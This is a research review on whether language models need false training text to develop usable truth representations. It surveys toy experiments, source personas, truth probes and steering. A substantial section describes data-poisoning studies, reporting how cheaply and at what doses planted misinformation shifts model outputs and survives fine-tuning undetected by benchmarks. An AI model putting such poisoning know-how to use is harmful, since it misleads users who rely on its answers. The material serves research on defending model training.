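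The correct solution still held about 65% against the error that the digit selected, so the third row may not reflect a preference for predictable falsehoods. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 43% of the probability was on the correct solution, a quarter on the selected error and a third on errors that the rule would not have produced for that problem. A model that had mastered both the arithmetic and the digit rule would score 50%. Some of the shortfall may be uncertainty about the arithmetic, which Krestnikov's data cannot separate from a preference for falsehoods. The safer conclusion is that the correct solution loses its advantage once a model can predict the error.

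The advantage over random errors may also depend on the model's design. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design scored 51.2% against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a model of nearly the same size with the newer design.

Only the result for consistent errors carried over to ordinary text. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made false versions by swapping names, either at random or consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". With consistent swaps, models trained on an equal mix of true and false paragraphs gave the true one the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not favor the truth. With random swaps, they did so in about 70% of pairs, but this figure is uninformative because so many swaps are possible that even a model with no preference for truth would give the true paragraph the higher probability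 in nearly every pair.

### What removing every error achieves

Krestnikov also trained models on corpora with no false solutions, as a perfect truth filter would produce. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was then 99.7%. This is not exactly comparable with the 59.0% for random errors because the test sets differ. The 99.7% is for arithmetic problems with 18 candidate strings each, and the 59.0% is for four types of problem with an average of 12 possible errors. Adding candidate strings lowers the correct solution's share, and some types of problem are harder than others.

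The first and last rows of the table of larger models can be compared more closely because they use the same set of errors. Removing all the errors raised the share from about 55% to about 98%. In this setting, filtering added some 40 points to the share in a base model's output, while the models' own discounting of random errors added about 5. The difference is this large partly because half of the original corpus was false, far more than a web corpus would contain on most subjects.

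### Scattered errors and the most likely answer

The split among errors distorts the pairwise test, but it also makes the answers that users see more accurate. Developers often run models at a low *temperature*. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example with one correct solution at 0.5 and ten errors at 0.05, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.0025. After rescaling, the correct solution has a probability of 0.25 ÷ 0.275, or 91%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the most likely answer, which in this example is the correct one.

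*Transcendence* (2024) proves a general version of this. If a source gives a random answer some of the time and a correct one otherwise, a model that learns to imitate it will outperform it at a low enough temperature. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of facts, simulated 100 sources that each got 20% of the facts right, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the sources wrote. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but was about as unreliable as its sources at temperature 1.

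This works because every source made different mistakes. Consistent with this, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems at temperature zero when trained with random errors, and 35.5% when trained with one false rule.

When many sources make the same error, lowering the temperature can make a model repeat it more often. If 60% of the relevant text gives the same wrong answer, a model that matches these frequencies will always give that answer at temperature zero. Krestnikov varied the share of false solutions in the training data for his smallest models and found that they favored the majority answer. When 60% of solutions used the false rule, the models ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible error.

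Abreu and colleagues point out that the correct answer can still be the most common one if people write mostly about subjects they know. Lawyers are more likely than other people to write about the law, so their answers may outnumber repetitions of a popular misconception. In the simulation, models were almost perfectly accurate when sources kept to their own subjects, even if each source knew only 1% of the facts. However, the simulation seems to have generated each source's errors separately, which would make it a weak test of errors that many sources share.

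### Grouping sources by reliability

A model could also do better than follow the majority by recognising which sources are reliable. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models do this. They describe a corpus as the work of many *agents*, such as a newspaper or a conspiracy site. Agents that tend to be truthful share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and together they form a truthful *persona*. A model that infers the persona from a passage can use it to predict how truthful the rest will be. This would also explain why true statements might cluster together, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis requires.

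The researchers tested the idea with invented arithmetic. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they randomly chose one to count as true. Each equation began with a token naming its agent. In one corpus, for every operator, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other corpus, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was reliable overall.

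Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on these corpora, then used probes to predict whether a model's next answer would be true. They tested the probes on operators that the probes had not been trained on. The probes did better when the corpus contained a truthful persona. Without one, their results varied widely between runs.

A second experiment tested how models would answer when an agent used an operator it had not been paired with in training. The researchers trained models on equations from seven agents but left out every equation that paired four of those agents with one particular operator. When the corpus contained a truthful persona, the models answered truthfully for truthful agents and untruthfully for untruthful ones. Without that persona, they answered falsely even for the most truthful agent, because the agent most similar to it was wrong about that operator.

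These results show that a model can learn to sort agents into groups, but they are weaker evidence that it learns anything about truth. Since the researchers chose the true meanings at random, the two groups differed only in which meanings they used. Conspiracy theorists who agree with one another would form just as good a persona. This matches Krestnikov's experiment, where a consistent false system did about as well as the correct one. Each equation also began with the agent's name, which made the task easier than it would be with web text, where a model has to infer the source from the writing.

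The experiment does not test the exposure hypothesis either, because both corpora contained many false equations. Joshi and colleagues varied how falsehoods were distributed among agents but never removed them. One possible implication is that filtering out whole unreliable sites would leave mainly the occasional errors of good sources, so a model would have less false text to imitate, but a text's source would be a weaker clue to the errors that remained.

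### Choosing between two stored answers

The finding most relevant to controllable truthfulness is that the arithmetic models apparently computed both the true and the false answer, then selected one to suit the agent. Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to read the true answer from the activations and another to read the false one. The first was correct for 92% to 100% of equations, depending on the agent, and the second for 79% to 96%. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation were correct for at most 48%.

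If large models do the same, fine-tuning could make them more truthful just by changing which answer they select. Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They fine-tuned it on true answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on other questions from the same set. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% when scored by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% when scored by human raters. The test questions were factually unrelated to the fine-tuning questions, so the model could not have learnt the new answers from the fine-tuning examples.

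Some of this gain probably comes from the format of the test. The researchers acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, human raters found an increase from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of more than 10 points. Fine-tuning on false answers had a clearer effect there, lowering the figure to 31%.

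None of this shows that learning a false answer in pretraining is useful. A model trained without the false answer would not have to select against it, but it might also lack a general tendency towards truth that fine-tuning could strengthen. To find out, researchers would have to give the same post-training to models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered corpora, then compare their remaining errors. Krestnikov did no post-training, and Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned only a model whose pretraining they had not controlled.

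### Later work on sources and personas

Reliability can also affect how much a model learns from a text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the other training data, and statements with the second did not. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags, without giving it further evidence about either tag's reliability. The model learned more from the new statements with the first tag. A small model trained from scratch showed the same effect, though weakly.

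*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a related result for junk text made up of random invented facts. When seven eighths of a corpus was junk, models stored much less of the useful knowledge in the rest. Marking the useful texts with a special token, much as a web address might identify Wikipedia, reversed part of this loss.

Both results suggest that a model can partly filter its own training data if something identifies the reliable sources. But in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the only sign of reliability was agreement with other data. They warn that a widespread conspiracy theory could look reliable for the same reason.

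Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea of personas from truthfulness to character in general. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic, where they work, is confident that this explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that the explanation is complete.

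*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on incorrect answers in one narrow field can make it behave badly in others, by activating features that represent a "misaligned persona". Steering along these features strengthened or weakened the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with such features. They mainly found stories about villains and domination, which a truth filter would have no reason to remove. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) try to instil the desired character during pretraining by adding first-person reflections to about a tenth of the documents.

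### Which errors a filter should target

Shared misconceptions need more filtering than scattered errors. Suppose 100 pages answer a question, 40 of them correctly, and the other 60 repeat the same myth. A filter that removes 80% of the false pages and none of the correct ones leaves 12 false pages. The myth's share falls from 60% to 23%, and the correct answer becomes the most common. If the 60 false pages had all made different mistakes, the correct answer would have been the most common before filtering. The filter would still reduce errors at higher temperatures, but it would not change the model's most likely answer.

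A developer who can check only some claims should therefore begin with errors that many pages repeat, which are also the easiest to list in advance. A filter based on whether other documents agree with a claim would miss these errors and catch the scattered ones.

Some pages that contain errors are worth keeping. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on synthetic maths problems whose solutions included wrong steps, each followed immediately by a correction. These models reasoned more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Pages that debunk a myth similarly state an error and then correct it.

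## Misinformation placed in realistic training data

Several groups have planted false claims in the training data of ordinary language models, which learn from far more varied text than Krestnikov's small models did. Most were studying *data poisoning*, in which an attacker publishes text hoping that developers will train on it. Their experiments also show what can happen when a filter misses a falsehood.

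Some of these groups pretrained models from scratch with the false text mixed in, so the models were exposed to it while they were learning the facts. Others took a finished model, which had already learned the correct answers, and continued its training on false claims. Continued training takes much less compute, but the model sees the false text last and usually in high concentration, so this method probably exaggerates the harm that the same text would do in a web corpus. It also can't show whether a model needs false text to form a direction for truth, because the original pretraining corpus already contained plenty of it.

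### Pretraining from scratch

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In one experiment, 0.1% of the tokens came from invented conversations in which an assistant always favoured a chosen side of a comparison. Fifty of the comparisons were between products and 50 were factual. In the factual ones, the assistant always gave the wrong answer, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless conversations and trained them further on human preferences.

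After all this, the models still favoured the planted answers on held-out questions more often than models pretrained without the misinformation. The 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with an invented area for each. The misinformation was a small share of the corpus, but its 100 million tokens included at least a million for each comparison, far more than there is for most errors on the web.

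Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, varied the dose. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text in which planted passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, or none. Each passage favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same chat and safety examples, which contained no planted text. To test a model, they measured how often it gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the difference from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points:

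| Parameters | 0.001%, base model | 0.001%, fine-tuned | 0.1%, base model | 0.1%, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, especially in the larger models. Afterward, the exposed models had slightly more bias than the clean ones at every dose. They should have had less if exposure had made the bias easier to control. With only three pairs of companies, differences of two or three points could be noise, so exposure seems not to have helped and to have done the larger models little harm.

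These results are only weak evidence about truthfulness, because the planted statements were closer to opinions than to checkable falsehoods and the fine-tuning did not teach the models to reject them. Graf and colleagues also tested the base models in the format of the planted text and the fine-tuned models in a chat format. This difference may account for some of the drop in bias, but it would not explain why larger models lost more of it.

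In a *Nature Medicine* article, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted generated articles containing medical falsehoods in the Pile, a widely used training collection that includes medical literature. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, over 7% of answers were harmful at this dose and over 10% at ten times the dose. These rates include harmful answers that a clean model would also give, so they do not measure how much harm a tenfold reduction in false text would prevent.

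*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A developer relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed the damage.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. The check had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, so for every 100 harmful answers it would catch about 92 and also flag about 21 harmless ones. False alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged answers if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The check doesn't depend on the model's own ability to detect falsehood, so the model wouldn't need to have seen false text in pretraining. But the check does require a reliable database, and few subjects have one as good as medicine's.

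### Continued training on false facts

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) only on statements about 52 subjects. Each statement had a true version and a plausible false version, such as hockey players hitting a puck or a ball. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The false answers mostly replaced correct ones, while the share of unclear answers stayed fairly stable.

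The researchers also tested the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, and on a benchmark for helpful and harmless behaviour. Six of the eight comparisons showed no significant change. TruthfulQA tests whether learning some falsehoods affects a model's answers about others, and the results give no sign that exposure made the models more truthful in general. Their common-sense reasoning got much worse, while further training without false statements caused only a modest drop.

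Churina and colleagues then tried to reverse this effect with *activation patching*. While a poisoned model processed a question, they replaced its activation at one layer with the activation from a clean model. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching worked less well when the model preferred the false answer more strongly. It is not a practical remedy, since anyone with the clean model could use that instead, but the results suggest that repeating a specific falsehood makes a model harder to steer away from it, regardless of how exposure to false text affects the model's general representation of truth.

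### False answers and the decisions that depend on them

These studies mostly measured the damage by asking the model about the planted claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, also measured decisions that depend on the answer. They continued training eight models on statements about capital cities, some false, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The dose was the number of false statements added per country. Each control model received the same number of added statements in the same positions, but with the true capitals.

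At the main dose of 1,000 false statements per target country, the false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens for the two smallest models. The corpus still contained 465 true statements about each country, so the false ones outnumbered them about two to one. This is a far higher concentration than any ordinary web corpus would have.

The direct test compared the probabilities of the true and the false capital as continuations of a sentence. The decision came from a guessing game that did not appear in training. A board shows eight cities, including both capitals. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", then picks the city that best fits the answers. The correct answers for any two cities differ on exactly four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer cannot change the pick. The false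 capital beats the true one only if at least three of those four answers match it, or if two do and it wins the tie-break.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital picked in game, control → poisoned | Game accuracy, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
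| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capitals 95.8% to 100% of the time in the direct test, but training on misinformation raised the share of false picks in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

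For the smallest model, most of this gap appears when the question changes form. The model chose the false capital 94.5% of the time when it had to select from eight names. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. It has learnt to complete a sentence about France with "Berlin", but it often fails to use this when answering a question about a list of cities.

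The game's tolerance for errors explains much of the rest. If the four separating answers were independent, at least three would favour the false capital in about 21% of games, close to the observed rate. A different decision rule could let more of the false answers through.

Counting how often a model picks the false capital also understates the damage. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy but picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the program may pick a third city.

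A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. At a dose of 500, the smallest model preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. Its preference for the true capital had almost disappeared, which a test that records only the more probable answer would not detect.

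The matched controls are needed because further training can harm a model even when every statement in the training data is true. Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on false statements about capital cities. The model trained on true statements lost only 0.31 points less, a difference that was not significant.

The way researchers plant a false claim probably affects how much it influences a model's decisions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The models consistently used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, unless the claims were absurd. The researchers found that the variety of the documents was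 a major reason. Tian and Rizoiu, by contrast, repeated short sentences from five templates. Rumours on the web come with stories, arguments and supposed evidence, so they may affect decisions more than the capitals did.

### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the bushfires in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, many for lesser matters, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

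The researchers continued training a small Qwen model on data in which 100 passages based on these posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. (The model is called Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) Control models were trained on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. The researchers trained three models per condition and asked each one 12 questions about the fires. Only two of the questions mentioned arson or deliberate lighting. Of the 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, 15 included the claim that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

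Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. To find out which part of the posts taught the false story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but mentioned "arrests for arson" still led to the false claim in 7 of 12 answers. Passages that gave the wrong number but described charges never led to it. A filter that checked only figures would therefore leave the more harmful part of the story in the corpus.

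The wrong number also had effects after the models mostly stopped repeating it. About a quarter of the way through training, models exposed to the false posts answered "183" to 22 of 48 questions about the number of people charged. By the end, only 3 answers gave that number, but many others had changed to 133. When the researchers checked whether each answer exceeded 50 or 100, wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Some of these errors were unrelated to the posts, because models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and ended with 68 wrong results.

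A prompt could suppress the false story. When the question explained the correct legal categories, none of the 12 answers from the exposed models claimed that there had been arson arrests. Such a prompt is useful if a system can look up reliable information first, but a user who has to ask about the fires is unlikely to know the categories.

### Correcting a false fact after training

In the experiment most relevant to control, Tian and Rizoiu gave poisoned and clean models the same corrective training. Leaving the false statements out of further training was not enough to correct the poisoned models. After 2,048 training steps without the affected countries, these models began their answers with a false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

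Training on the true capitals restored the correct answers but sharply reduced accuracy in the game. In one study, false statements had replaced all the true ones about the target countries. After correction, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Their accuracy in the game fell from between 81% and 94% to an average of 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models given the same training scored 88.4%. The poisoned models picked the false capitals in only 25 of 825 games, but they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct.

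This result is weak evidence against the exposure hypothesis. It comes from three runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and false statements would rarely replace every true statement about a subject in a web corpus. When the researchers added false statements alongside true ones, correction lowered the poisoned models' accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%. After correction, the poisoned models did better than the clean models in some runs and worse in others. In a similar experiment with Llama, correction damaged the clean models too, so the training method may be part of the problem.

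### Detection and the missing experiment

Slocum and colleagues showed a model a text based on a false claim planted in its training data and asked what was wrong with the text. The model usually failed to find the falsehood unless the claim was very implausible. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements also tended to classify the planted claims as true and the facts they contradicted as false.

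A stricter test gave a more mixed result. The researchers planted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate true from false claims across many subjects, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even the detections may not show that the model represented the claims as false, because the generated documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe could use traces of this.

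Learning a falsehood as fact therefore seems to make a model worse at detecting that falsehood. This is compatible with the exposure hypothesis, which predicts that seeing many falsehoods helps a model recognise others. Apart from Churina and colleagues' use of TruthfulQA, these experiments hardly tested that prediction, and they presented the planted claims as true. Two other projects teach models to reject false claims, but only after pretraining. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning on falsehoods labelled as false, and *Beyond Belief* (2026) trains finished models not to act on misinformation.

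The direct test would vary the share of false text in pretraining, then measure how well the models detect falsehoods or how well steering or post-training makes them truthful. A limited search of the literature found no such experiment. Graf and colleagues came closest. They pretrained models from scratch with different doses of planted text and gave every model the same fine-tuning, but they planted preferences between companies and did not measure detection. The larger obstacle at this scale is that a model with 1.3 billion parameters may know too few facts for a good test of truthfulness. Compute is a smaller obstacle, since their largest model took only about nine hours to pretrain on four server nodes.

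## Truth directions in models trained on ordinary web text

Most research on truth directions uses finished models such as Llama, whose developers filtered web text for things like language and quality but, as far as anyone has reported, not for truth. These studies show how well developers can detect and reduce falsehood in a model trained on plenty of it. None of them includes a model trained without falsehoods, so they can't show what such a model would lack. The exposure hypothesis predicts a usable truth direction in Llama, but finding one would also be compatible with the rival view.

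### Inference-time intervention

ITI was an early sign that a truth direction could help with control. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, an early open model with 1,024 attention heads. They turned the 817 questions of TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each labelled true or false, and recorded the activation of every head at the last token of each pair. They then trained a separate linear probe on each head and tested it on pairs held out from training. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. (A probe that always answered "false" would score about 56%, because the set contains more false answers than true ones.)

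The researchers kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each one they computed a direction θ, the average activation on true pairs minus the average on false pairs, and the standard deviation σ of the activations along it. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced the output *x* of each chosen head with

*x′* = *x* + ασθ

at every token. They settled on α = 15. This is a very large push, 15 times the normal spread, but it changes fewer than 5% of the heads.

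| Model | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

Vicuna, like Alpaca, is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The middle score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, which penalises replies such as "I have no comment". Stronger pushes produced more such replies. The last column shows the harm to general ability. Vicuna's loss rose by 0.73, so it typically gave the actual next token about half as much probability as before.

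The gains are large, but putting example questions with truthful answers in the prompt did better on LLaMA-7B. This raised the model's combined score to 49.5%, and adding ITI to the prompting raised it only to 51.4%. In a multiple-choice version of the test, ITI barely changed how often LLaMA-7B gave a true answer the highest probability, from 25.7% to 25.9%. ITI seems to have changed what the model wrote more than how it ranked the listed answers.

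The directions helped somewhat outside TruthfulQA. Without further fitting, they raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score from 35.7% to 40.2% and its accuracy at choosing between a true and a false answer to real search queries from 46.6% to 51.3%.

Li, Patel and colleagues also found that probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the share of questions LLaMA-7B answered truthfully. They took this as evidence that the model contains information about truth that it doesn't use. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples from the same test and only has to judge finished answers, while the model has to answer questions written to elicit false answers. As its title indicates, the more recent *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (2026) disputes the general claim that models contain more information about truth than their answers show.

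### Truth, likelihood and negation

Finding a truth direction with TruthfulQA is difficult because many of its questions are misleading. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, instead used short statements with a fixed form, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They trained probes on some subjects and tested them on others, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

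Wording doesn't explain this kind of transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without any model's activations, and they scored close to chance on most of the datasets. A classifier trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations scored 50%, while the probes had scored 96% and 99%.

Nor does the direction simply separate likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model considers "France" the most probable country, although it makes the statement false. For negated translations, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on such statements.

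They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output by adding a direction to the activations for a false translation and asking the model to label the statement. They measured how far its answer moved towards the one it gives for true statements, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-averages direction from the city statements scored 0.85. The direction from a logistic-regression probe, trained on the same data and about as accurate, scored only 0.33, so a direction that detects truth well can still be poor at controlling the output.

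A high steering score does not by itself show that a direction tracks truth. In the same test, a direction computed only from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, although it was a poor guide to truth. True statements are nearly always the likely ones in these translations, so steering towards likelihood has much the same effect as steering towards truth.

Negation caused the best-known failures of early probes. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained them with two directions: *g*, which marks truth in any statement, and *q*, which reverses when the statement is negated. In a simplified form of their account, a true affirmative statement shifts the activation by *g* + *q* and a true negated one by *g* − *q*. False statements shift it the opposite way. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction *g* + *q*, so its reading on a true negated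 statement is

(*g* + *q*)·(*g* − *q*) = |*g*|² − |*q*|².

If *g* and *q* are equally long, the reading is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *q* is longer, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem, because *q* cancels out of the average and leaves *g*.

A classifier built on this idea detected lies with 95% accuracy in scenarios where Llama-3-8B had a reason to lie, compared with 79% for logistic regression, according to a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum.

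The relative lengths of *g* and *q* vary by layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, *q* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *g* for about 10%, and probes trained on affirmative statements gave reversed results on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, *g* and *q* were about equal. In later layers *g* dominated and the probes handled negation well. The failure on negated statements seems to come mostly from probing too early in the network.

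### New tasks and formats

Later work has found several limits on how far truth probes transfer. These studies usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

One limit of truth directions is that they transfer poorly to statements that take more computation to check. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but lay along another direction. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

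The prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the best direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the statements alone. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also tested transfer across logical forms and found it strong, as Poulis and colleagues report, but found weaker transfer to harder question sets.

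*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Post-training seems to contribute to this failure, since probes trained on the first four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. A truth direction learned in pretraining may therefore be less useful in the model that people use.

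Researchers disagree about whether one truth direction works for all kinds of statements and tasks. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together and found that it did well on each, so they concluded that a general direction exists alongside more specific ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which examines whether a model's own answers are correct, trained probes on all tasks but one and found that they did substantially worse on the held-out task. These results are compatible, because a direction may fit every task in its training data and still fail on a new one. Performance on new tasks matters most to a developer who can't anticipate every kind of falsehood.

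Some probes fail because the model's activations no longer separate true statements from false ones as clearly. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, then trained a new probe on each altered version. The new probe should have found the separation if it was still there. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but the separation weakened as the text became less like ordinary training data. It weakened to varying degrees across ten models. Machine translation may have introduced some errors, but that would not explain the effect of the typos.

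### When the output departs from the activations

A model can encode whether a statement is true and still continue with something false. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with statements about which languages people speak. Linear probes separated true statements from false ones with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Yet the model's probability of giving the correct language was about 4.55 times lower when a statement followed two false ones than when it followed two true ones.

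They then steered the model at layer 11 along a difference-of-averages direction for truth, with α = 3. This partly restored the probability of the correct answer, which false statements in the context had lowered. The fact was evidently still available to the model.

This is the most direct evidence from an ordinary model that a truth direction can counteract the effect of false text. But exposure to false text in training may also have caused the model's sensitivity to false context, as it did in the toy networks with trainable attention. When those networks were trained only on true sequences, they developed neither the sensitivity nor a truth direction. The Llama-3-8B results don't show whether a model trained on filtered web text would need the correction.

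Steering also seems better at strengthening correct answers than at replacing wrong ones. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. The effects were smallest when the wrong answer had been more probable before steering. Directions specific to one kind of data increased the ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced it by about 7%, so a direction that detects many kinds of falsehood isn't necessarily the best one for control. The general direction may have done badly on plain factual questions because it was partly based on sycophancy.

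### Truth or common belief

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't use their statements to distinguish truth from common belief. Nearly everyone who has heard of Paris correctly believes that it is in France, so a direction that represented popular belief instead of truth would pass every test on such statements.

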